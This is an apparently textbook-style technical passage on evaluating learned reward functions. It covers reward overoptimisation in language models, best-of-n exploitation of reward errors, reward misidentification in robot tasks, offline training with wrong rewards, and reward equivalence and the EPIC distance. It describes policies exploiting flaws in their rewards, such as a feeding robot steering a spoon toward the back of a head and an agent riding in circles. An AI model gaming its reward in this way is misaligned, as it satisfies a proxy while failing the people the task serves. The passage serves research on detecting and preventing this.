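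To respond, the new policy picks a type and samples from the old system until a response of that type appears, which takes at most 20 attempts on average in this example. If attempts are not capped, the deployed policy's value equals the value of its choices among types, so evaluators can estimate it without ratios for whole responses. They still have to assume ignorability, and the new policy can only use kinds of response that the old system already gives.

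## Why policy returns are a poor test of a learned reward

Developers often judge a learned reward R̂ by the return of a policy π trained on it. If they measure that return with R̂ itself, as J_R̂(π), the score rises when the policy exploits errors in R̂. The return under the true reward, J_R(π), is the right measure of the policy, but it is weak evidence about R̂ because it also depends on the environment, the training algorithm and sometimes the data.

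### Scoring a policy by the reward it was trained on

J_R̂(π) has no fixed zero. Suppose a task never ends and γ is 0.99. Adding 1 to the learned reward at every step adds 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 to the value of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged, so a value of 120 may mean the same as a value of 20. Human comparisons of equally long trajectories cannot settle the constant, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two totals, where the constant cancels. (The constant does matter if episodes can end early. It adds 39.5 to an episode of 50 steps and 95.1 to one of 300, so it rewards the agent for staying alive.)

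Researchers can fix the zero by convention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each reward model so that the initial policy's average score is 0. A score then measures improvement over that policy, but the improvement may still come from errors in R̂.

Suppose R̂ is R plus independent noise, R and the noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a developer generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score. This is called best-of-n sampling. For a random response, the noise averages 0. The best of 10 has an average learned score of 2.18 and an average true score of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, these averages are 4.58 and 2.29. Gao and colleagues show that in this model the true gain is the learned gain multiplied by Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(noise)), which is one half here. The same R̂ therefore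 overstates the value of the chosen response by more as n grows.

The true score still rises in this example, but it can fall if a few responses have very large errors. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that gives it a learned score of 10 and a true score of −5, while R̂ scores all the others correctly and their scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Responses generated | Average learned score of the chosen one | Average true score |
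|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 3.22 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 7.51 | −1.97 |

The average error on a random response is only 0.015, so a check on ordinary responses would make this reward look excellent.

### Overoptimisation in language models

Gao and colleagues call this pattern overoptimisation, where optimising the learned reward beyond some point lowers the true one. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

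They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the new policy's distribution of responses is from the original one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β and is back to 0 at d = α / β. The whole gain has therefore disappeared by the time the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

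Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this last result rests on only two policy sizes. It also cites work on other tasks in which more capable agents often got higher proxy rewards but lower true rewards than weaker agents, so a stronger optimiser may still make the problem worse.

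Later research found similar curves for methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. GPT-4's judgements stood in for true reward.

Gao's team found no equally simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, no policy can gain more than

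σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data impose a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. A policy can at best pick the best of the relevant responses among those 2M, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can raise the learned score without raising the limit on the true gain.

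Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones, it explained about 95% to 96%. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the evidence supports very slow growth more strongly than it supports this exact formula. They found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer with only R̂ cannot do. They left tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

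*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time. It also warns that a model that reasons better as an evaluator is not necessarily more robust when a policy trains against it. Developers can instead score the finished policy with a different judge, which helps only if that judge doesn't share the reward model's errors. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that write their verdicts as text, compares the trained policies head to head and ranks them separately for each evaluator.

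Some risk remains for almost any imperfect reward. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues on when raising the return under one reward can never lower the return under another. Except in trivial cases, such as a constant reward, the two rewards must rank all policies identically. The result shows that a harmful policy exists, but not how often training will find one.

### Two errors, and why more logs reduce only one

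Evaluators who cannot run the policy may use the methods from the previous sections to estimate J_R̂(π) from logs. If Ĵ is their estimate, its total error as an estimate of J_R(π) is

J_R(π) − Ĵ = [J_R(π) − J_R̂(π)] + [J_R̂(π) − Ĵ].

The first bracket is the reward error and the second is the estimation error. With good coverage and a sound estimator, more logs shrink the estimation error. The reward error does not depend on the logs, so it stays the same unless somebody improves R̂.

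Suppose R̂ is too high by 0.05 at every step and γ is 0.99, so the reward error is −5. Suppose also that Ĵ is an unbiased estimate of J_R̂(π), with a standard error of 2 with 10,000 logs.

| Logs | Standard error | 95% interval around Ĵ | Chance that it contains J_R(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 5 | ±9.8 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 2 | ±3.9 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | ±0.4 | Practically 0% |

More data narrows the interval around the wrong value, so an evaluator who sees only the interval becomes more confident as the interval becomes less likely to contain the true value.

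Since only the transitions that π visits matter, *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) bounds the reward error by the expected sum of the absolute differences between the two rewards along the policy's own path. The actual error can be much smaller than this bound, because overestimates at some steps can offset underestimates at others. But training on R̂ makes such luck less likely. Suppose R̂ gives the correct value for π_R, the best policy under R. Then for π_R̂, the best policy under R̂,

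J_R̂(π_R̂) ≥ J_R̂(π_R) = J_R(π_R) ≥ J_R(π_R̂).

The learned reward can therefore overestimate the value of its own best policy but never underestimate it. The same reasoning explained why the highest of several policy estimates tends to be too high.

Reward error shrinks with more logs if they contain rewards from R. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) derives a similar split for an evaluator who estimates each reward by averaging the true rewards recorded for that state and action. Every new record then improves the reward estimate as well. If the evaluator instead scores the records with a fixed R̂, more records don't reduce the reward error. To reduce it, the evaluator needs new human labels, preferably on the transitions that π visits.

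### The rollout method

The rollout method trains a policy on R̂, runs it, and scores its behaviour by R or by human judgement. It avoids the reward error above, because R̂ plays no part in the scoring. But a conclusion about the reward itself needs two further premises:

- If the policy behaves well, R̂ is a good reward.
- If the policy behaves badly, R̂ is a bad reward.

A case that breaks the first premise is a false positive, because a wrong reward passes. A case that breaks the second is a false negative. Gleave and colleagues describe both, and illustrate the false positive with three outcomes, A, B and C. Suppose they have these values:

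| Outcome | Intended reward R | Learned reward R̂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 |

An agent trained on either reward goes to A, so the rollout has zero regret. If A then closes, the agent trained on R̂ goes to C. The user gets 0, the worst possible result, when 6 was available. The first rollout could not have revealed this, because any reward that ranks A first leads to the same behaviour.

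The environment can also change without closing anything off. Gleave's team constructed two rewards for a small grid, Path and Cliff, that have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policies differ, because the best policy for Cliff takes a detour and accepts a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4. Rollouts in which the agent never slips would not distinguish the two rewards.

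Training levels can hide an error in the same way. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training, so agents can learn to run right instead of going for the coin. A learned reward for running right would pass a rollout test on those levels but fail if the coin were moved.

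### Bad behaviour from a correct reward

Reinforcement learning can fail even with a perfect reward. Suppose a robot must make twenty correct choices in a row, each between two actions, to open a door. It gets a reward of 1 if the door opens and 0 otherwise. If it starts by acting at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. After 10,000 attempts, it has probably received only rewards of 0 and learned nothing. An evaluator who judged the reward by the trained policy's performance would then reject a reward that expresses the task exactly.

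Evaluators can often tell the two kinds of failure apart by comparing the policy trained on R̂ with a reference policy, such as one trained on R. If the reference policy has a higher return under R̂, training failed to find a policy that does as well under R̂. R̂ may still have faults, but this comparison doesn't show them. If the policy trained on R̂ has a higher return under R̂ but a lower return under R, the two rewards rank the policies differently, so the fault lies at least partly in R̂.

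*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm. Reward models trained on about 52,000 preference comparisons correctly predicted 93% to 98% of unseen ones.

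| Task | Policy trained on | Return under R̂ | Return under R | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | R̂ | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reacher | R | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | R̂ | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | R | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch scratching | R̂ | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Itch scratching | R | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In all three tasks in the table, the policy with the higher return under R̂ has the lower return under R. Poor training cannot explain this, because the optimiser did find what R̂ scores highly. An evaluator who used J_R̂(π) to choose between the policies would therefore pick the wrong one in every task.

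Tien and colleagues call it reward misidentification when a learned reward predicts the test comparisons well but leads to bad behaviour once a policy optimises it. In most of the feeding data, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the model learned to use the signed difference in position, which nearly matches the distance while the spoon stays in front. The signed difference keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the trained robot moves the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In Reacher, the trained arm folds up and spins very fast. The model correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but it gave a high reward for the spinning, which was outside the training data.

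Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the Reacher policy. This worked because the researchers knew which inputs the true reward used, but a developer who has to learn the reward often won't know which inputs matter.

### One reward, two very different returns

The result of a rollout can also depend on which policy the evaluator runs. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a reward and a policy, called the generator, at the same time. It trains the reward to distinguish the expert's transitions from the generator's, and the generator to collect that reward. After training, the evaluator can score either the generator or a new policy trained on the final reward.

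Gleave and colleagues did both in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They also trained policies on the true reward, on a reward fitted to true reward labels, and on one learned from preferences. Their test maze has the wall in a different place. All returns are measured under the true reward, and returns closer to 0 are better.

| Reward | Generator | New policy, training maze | New policy, test maze |
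|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, from states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, from states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The second AIRL reward looks slightly better than the true reward when judged by its generator, but very poor when judged by new policies trained in the same maze. Gleave's team suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable on the transitions that the generator takes but not on those that a new policy meets as it learns. This fits how AIRL trains, because by the end the generator behaves much like the expert, and the reward gets little correction in places that only a beginner would visit. It is less likely that the new policies failed to optimise a good reward, since both AIRL rewards are also far from the true one under EPIC, which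 measures the distance between rewards directly.

In the test maze, policies trained on the preference reward had a higher average return (−5.04) than those trained on the true reward (−6.59). No reward can express the task better than the true one, so the difference must come from training, either because the learned reward was easier to optimise or because of chance variation between the nine runs.

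### Offline training can succeed with the wrong reward

The rollout method has a further weakness when training is offline, because the logs can produce good behaviour almost regardless of the reward.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in D4RL, a popular collection of offline datasets, with either zero or the dataset's average reward. The table shows returns under the true reward, averaged over three training runs. Besides the one-legged Hopper, it includes HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Maze2D, where a ball must reach a goal.

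| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Maze2D, small | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Maze2D, medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100, a policy trained on the constant average reward scores about 104 on the medium Hopper data. Shin and colleagues also trained policies on rewards learned from preferences, using five ways of choosing which comparisons to request, and these scored between 89 and 94. Those scores are weak evidence that the learned rewards captured the task, because a reward with no information about it did better. On the medium maze, the constant reward leads to a score of −16 and the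 best learned reward to 86. This gap is good evidence that the reward matters on the maze, where the ball travels to many different goals in the logs and nothing in them identifies the one the user wants.

One reason is that many offline algorithms partly imitate the logs. The algorithm in these experiments, advantage-weighted regression, copies logged actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. If every reward is zero, no action turns out better than expected, so all actions get equal weight and the algorithm reduces to behaviour cloning, which is plain imitation. When the logs come from an expert, imitating them is enough to produce a good policy.

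A wrong reward sometimes leads to better behaviour than copying the logs does, which imitation does not explain. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on D4RL and a set of robot-arm tasks. They used three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On some datasets, the resulting policies beat both behaviour cloning and the policy that collected the data, and occasionally policies trained on the true reward.

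Li and colleagues trace this to pessimism combined with biased data. Offline algorithms usually assign low values to actions that lead outside the logged states, because the logs don't show what happens there. This favours policies that can stay within those states for a long time. In the Hopper data, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the long trajectories are the ones in which it stays upright. A policy that stays within the data therefore has to keep the robot upright, whatever the reward.

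As a simplified example, suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99, and the algorithm assigns the lowest possible value, −100, once a trajectory leaves the data. Suppose also that the true reward is 0.5 per step while the robot is upright, so the reversed reward is −0.5.

| Steps before leaving the data | Estimated value, zero reward | Estimated value, reversed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −60.5 | −80.3 |
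| 300 | −4.9 | −52.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | −50.0 |

With either wrong reward, the best choice is to stay upright for as long as possible. The reversed reward penalises every upright step, but the assumed penalty for leaving the data is larger.

How the logs represent a fall matters here. Before training on wrong rewards, Li's team removed the transitions that ended an episode from the data for Hopper and a similar walking robot. If the algorithm had treated a fall as ending the episode with a value of 0, falling after 50 steps would be worth −19.8 under the reversed reward in this example, better than −50.0 for staying upright.

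The effect also depends on the data and the algorithm. In HalfCheetah, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so episode length is no guide to quality, and policies trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The true reward also mattered more in datasets that mix the behaviour of many policies, because a policy can stay within such data in many ways and only some are good. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the walking robot, while two algorithms with stronger guarantees of pessimism were much more robust.

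When a policy does well after training on the reverse of the intended reward, the first premise of the rollout method fails completely. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. They measure how much the data help by dividing an estimate of the best possible return by the gap between that estimate and the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst control reaches 90, the measure is 10, and a return of 92 from a learned reward is weak evidence that the reward is good. If the worst control reaches 20, the measure is 1.25, and the same return is much stronger evidence.

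Data can also be biased against the user's aims. Li and colleagues warn that offline training may then produce bad behaviour even with the correct reward, so judging the reward by the policy's behaviour would wrongly reject it.

### When the policy's return is the right test

A developer who plans to deploy one fixed policy in one fixed environment needs to know J_R(π), not how good the learned reward is. If outcome A always stays available, the user gets 10 every time, and errors about B and C don't affect that return. In the training maze, the AIRL generators also earned returns close to those of policies trained on the true reward, even though their learned rewards were useless for training new policies.

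Rollouts can also be useful in practice because an optimiser may find errors that nobody thought to test for. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. EPIC did not detect the difference when the comparison used only transitions from a random policy or an expert, since neither visits that state often. The rollout method did, because new policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4.

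The reward itself matters when somebody will reuse it, for example to retrain the policy after the environment changes, to train a more capable model, or to share it with another team. Rollouts can provide better evidence for these uses if the evaluator trains several new policies, tests them in altered environments, and compares them with policies trained on R and on deliberately wrong rewards. Each of these checks requires more training and more trials in the environment, or in a simulator accurate enough to replace it.

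## When two reward functions count as the same

An evaluator can compare R̂ with R directly, without training a policy, but must first decide which differences matter. Two reward functions can give different numbers for almost every transition and still rank policies in the same order. A useful distance should be zero in that case and large when the two functions rank policies differently.

### Why numerical distance fails

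A natural first choice is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences over all transitions. We can test it in an environment with two states, X and Y. In each state, one action leads to X and the other to Y, and γ is 0.5. The reward depends only on the transition, so four numbers describe it, in the order XX, XY, YX, YY. Take two rewards:

R = (0, 1, 0, 0)
R′ = (0, 2, −2, −1)

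Under R, the agent earns 1 each time it moves from X to Y. R′ ranks all policies in the same order as R, although it looks quite different.

| Reward | L2 distance from R | Ordering of policies |
|---|---|---|
| 100R | 99 | Same as R |
| R′ | 2.45 | Same as R |
| −R | 2 | Opposite to R |

The L2 distance places −R closer to R than R′ is, although optimising −R gives the worst possible policy under R. Opposite rewards can also be very close together. For example, 0.01R and −0.01R are only 0.02 apart. Skalse and colleagues point out in *STARC* that both failures occur for any reward that isn't constant, since scaling it can make the distance as large or small as we like.

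Dividing each reward by its own L2 norm solves the problem of scale. The distance from R to 100R becomes 0, and the distance from 0.01R to −0.01R becomes 2. But R and R′ are still 0.82 apart, so a good distance has to ignore more than scale.

### Positive scaling

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant c multiplies every return by c, so the ordering of policies stays the same, while a negative constant reverses it.

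Scale can still affect training. Many algorithms add a bonus for random behaviour, or a penalty for moving away from an initial policy, with a fixed weight. If the reward becomes 100 times larger, the bonus or penalty becomes 100 times smaller relative to it, and training produces a different policy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that for one standard objective of this type, scaling is the only one of the three transformations described here that changes the resulting policy. A distance that ignores scale is therefore suitable if the developer adjusts the weight to match the reward.

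### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that developers add to guide a learning agent. They showed that an extra reward is harmless if it has the form

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ is any function of the state. In our example, R′ is the result of shaping R with Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 2. The reward for XY becomes 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 2, and the reward for YY becomes 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1.

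To see why shaping is harmless, add up the extra terms along a trajectory:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to 0 as T grows, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Since a policy cannot influence the starting state, every policy's value shifts by the same amount.

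| States visited | Return under R | Return under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| X, X, X, X, … | 0 | 0 |
| X, Y, Y, Y, … | 1 | 1 |
| X, Y, X, Y, … | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Y, Y, Y, Y, … | 0 | −2 |
| Y, X, Y, X, … | 0.67 | −1.33 |

Returns from X are unchanged, and all returns from Y are lower by 2. This can change the ranking of trajectories that start in different states. For example, alternating from Y has a higher return than staying in X under R, but a lower one under R′. The change doesn't affect the choice of policy, because a policy doesn't determine the starting state.

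Adding a constant c to every reward is also shaping if the task never ends, with Φ equal to −c / (1 − γ) in every state. When an episode ends after T steps, shaping leaves a term γᵀΦ(s_T) in the return that depends on when and where the episode ended, so the potential of terminal states has to be 0, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes. That paper uses shaping to search for an equivalent reward that is easier for people to inspect.

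When a language model gives a single response, the prompt is the starting state and the episode ends after the response. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt is therefore potential-based shaping, where that prompt has a potential of −5. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine this constant, and the best response doesn't depend on it.

Other extra rewards can change the best policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal but subtracts nothing for a step away from it. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching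 the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back loses the extra 3, and the round trip earns −2, the same as without the extra reward. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when an agent they rewarded for cycling towards a goal rode in circles around its starting point.

Shaping can make a task much easier to learn without changing the ordering of policies. If Φ(s) is the highest expected return available from s, the best action has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent can choose well by looking only one step ahead. Ng and colleagues found that even approximate potentials substantially reduced learning time. Two rewards at distance zero may therefore produce different policies when training time is limited.

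### S′-redistribution

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal chance. One reward function gives 2 for reaching A and 0 for reaching B, while another gives 1 in either case. The expected reward is 1 under both. Because a policy's value is an expectation, every policy has the same value under both reward functions, although individual trajectories have different returns.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this change S′-redistribution. The reward can change in any way that preserves its expected value over next states for each state and action. An impossible transition contributes nothing to this expectation, so its reward can take any value.

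S′-redistribution is harmless only while the transition probabilities stay the same. If the action starts to lead to A 60% of the time, rewards of 2 for A and 0 for B average 1.2, while rewards of 1 for both still average 1. Larger rewards can widen the gap. Rewards of −504 for A and 506 for B also average 1 when A and B are equally likely, but they average −100 when A has a 60% chance.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this. Redistributing the original reward can give every state-action pair whose transition probabilities change any expected reward in the new environment. A method that learns a reward only up to S′-redistribution therefore guarantees very little once the environment changes, even slightly. In practice, limits on the size of the learned reward would reduce the problem.

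Potential shaping doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, but it does depend on γ. If we keep R and R′ and raise γ from 0.5 to 0.9, moving from X to Y and staying there still earns 1 under R, but under R′ it earns 2 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −7. Staying in X earns 0 under both, so moving to Y is still better under R but is now worse under R′.

### Two notions of equivalence

Researchers use two different standards for treating rewards as equivalent:

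- **Same optimal policies in every environment.** The rewards must agree on the best policies for any transition probabilities and any starting states, with the states, actions and γ fixed.
- **Same ordering of all policies in one environment.** For any two policies, good or bad, J_R(π) > J_R(π′) exactly when J_R̂(π) > J_R̂(π′), with the transition probabilities fixed.

Gleave and colleagues aim for the first standard and define two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping. R and R′ are equivalent by this definition, so they have the same best policy even if the moves between X and Y become unreliable. The rewards of 2 and 0 are not equivalent to 1 and 1, because a change in the probabilities can make their best policies differ.

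The second standard allows S′-redistribution but requires the two rewards to rank all policies the same way. Training often stops before it finds an optimal policy, so the learned reward must also rank mediocre policies correctly. Agreement on the best policy in one environment is much weaker than either standard. In the earlier example with outcomes A, B and C, both rewards lead the agent to A, but they disagree about B and C.

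Two reward functions can rank individual trajectories the same way and still rank policies differently. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 3 under R, and 0, 2 and 3 under R̂. One policy always produces the middle trajectory, and another produces the worst or the best with equal probability. The second policy has an expected return of 1.5 under both rewards, which is higher than the first policy's return of 1 under R but lower than its return of 2 under R̂.

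### Exactly three transformations

Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards order all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

The proof, like the marginalised estimators, treats a policy's value as a sum of expected rewards weighted by discounted visits. Two rewards rank every possible pattern of visits the same way only if J_R̂ = a × J_R + b, with a positive. Scaling accounts for a and shaping for b. The only other possible differences between the rewards are changes that leave every policy's value unchanged.

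S′-redistribution is one such change, because it preserves every expected reward. Skalse and Abate find the others by counting dimensions. With S states and A actions, there are S × A expected rewards, while the possible visit patterns span S × (A − 1) + 1 dimensions. This leaves S − 1 independent ways to change the expected rewards without affecting any policy's value. Potentials that average 0 over the starting states provide all S − 1. The environment with X and Y has four expected rewards and three dimensions of visits, which leaves one such way.

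No equally simple result covers all environments at once. Skalse and Abate give a two-state example in which only one action in one state ever earns a reward. Under the first reward function, this action earns 1 if the agent stays and 0.5 if it moves to the other state. The second swaps these amounts. Whatever the transition probabilities, the action has a positive expected reward under both functions, and a policy's value depends only on how often it takes that action. The two functions therefore order all policies identically in every environment, but scaling and shaping cannot turn one into the other. Any two reward functions that are equivalent under the definition Gleave's team use have the same optimal policies in every environment, but so do some pairs that don't meet the definition.

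This is compatible with a further result of Ng and colleagues, that potential shaping is the only safe addition when nothing more is known about the environment. Their result concerns terms that a designer can add to any reward, whereas the swap in this example is safe only for particular rewards. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the two standards are equivalent for terms that must be safe with any reward. If the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so every policy must remain optimal after the addition. The added term must then give all policies the same value, so it cannot change their ordering under any other reward.

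The three transformations also describe what some kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) considers two common models of demonstrators who usually, but not always, choose good actions. Under either model, unlimited demonstrations determine the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution. If people behave as the model assumes, the learned reward then orders policies correctly in that environment. A distance that counted differences due to shaping or S′-redistribution would penalise a learning method for not recovering what cannot be learned from its data.

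### Why the distance should be a pseudometric

A pseudometric is a distance d, never negative, with three properties:

- d(x, x) = 0
- d(x, y) = d(y, x)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality.

A pseudometric can assign a distance of zero to two different reward functions, R and R′, that order every policy the same way. A metric can't, because it must be positive between any two different objects, so it would assign a positive error to a learned reward that orders every policy correctly. If the distance between R and R′ is zero, then by the triangle inequality they are equally far from any third reward, so it doesn't matter which one a benchmark uses as the intended reward.

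Gleave and colleagues point out that the triangle inequality also saves work when the intended reward, R, takes substantial resources to evaluate. Suppose researchers build a proxy that is easier to evaluate and show that it is within 0.05 of R. Any learned reward within 0.10 of the proxy is then within 0.15 of R, so they can check many learned rewards against the proxy without evaluating R again.

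A pseudometric can still treat the wrong rewards as equivalent. For example, a distance that is always 0 is a pseudometric. Designers must therefore choose which transformations should give a distance of zero. They usually implement this choice by canonicalisation, which converts each reward to a standard form before comparing them. If the developer will use the reward only in an environment with known transition probabilities, the distance can ignore scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution. If those probabilities may change, the distance should ignore scaling and shaping but not S′-redistribution, because rewards of −504 and 506 may no longer be equivalent to 1 and 1.

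## EPIC: comparing rewards without training a policy

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) is a distance between reward functions that ignores positive scaling and potential shaping. Gleave and colleagues designed it for cases where the transition probabilities may change, so it counts differences due to S′-redistribution. EPIC first removes the shaping from each reward, a step called canonicalisation, and then compares the results using a correlation, which ignores scale. Neither step trains a policy or uses the transition probabilities.

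### Removing the shaping

The canonically shaped reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

The lower-case letters denote the transition we want to evaluate. The capital letters are random variables. The evaluator draws S and S′ independently from the same distribution over states, and A from a distribution over actions.

The formula is easier to read if we write m(s) for E[R(s, A, S′)], the average reward for leaving s by a random action to a random next state, and m̄ for the average of m over all states. Then

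C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

The two terms after R are potential shaping with m as the potential, and subtracting a constant is also shaping if the task never ends. The canonical reward therefore has the same optimal policies as R.

Suppose R′ is R shaped by a potential Φ, whose average over states is Φ̄. The table shows what Φ adds to each term of C(R′). The last column gives the numbers for the move from X to Y in our two-state example, where γ = 0.5, Φ(X) = 0, Φ(Y) = 2 and both states are equally likely.

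| Term | Added by Φ | Move from X to Y |
|---|---|---|
| R′(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1 |
| γE[R′(s′, A, S′)] | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) | −0.75 |
| −E[R′(s, A, S′)] | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ | −0.5 |
| −γE[R′(S, A, S′)] | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ | 0.25 |

The second term cancels the potential of the next state, and the third cancels that of the current state. Each leaves behind an average potential, and the fourth term removes both averages. The potentials therefore sum to 0, so C(R′) equals C(R) for any potential. This requires S and S′ to have the same distribution, because otherwise their average potentials could differ.

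R and R′ give the same canonical reward for moving from X to Y. Under R, m(X) is 0.5, m(Y) is 0 and m̄ is 0.25, so the canonical reward is 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. Under R′, m(X) is 1, m(Y) is −1.5 and m̄ is −0.25, so it is 2 − 0.75 − 1 + 0.125 = 0.375.

| Transition | R | R′ | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
| Y to X | 0 | −2 | 0.125 |
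| Y to Y | 0 | −1 | −0.125 |

The cancellation works for any choice of state and action distributions, but concentrating them on a few states or actions can make the result sensitive to an error on a single transition. Suppose R̂ is wrong by 10 on one transition. With 100 equally likely states, 4 equally likely actions and γ = 0.99, this changes the correction that canonicalisation adds to any other transition by at most 0.025. If one state has half the probability and the faulty transition starts and ends in that state, the change can reach 1.9.

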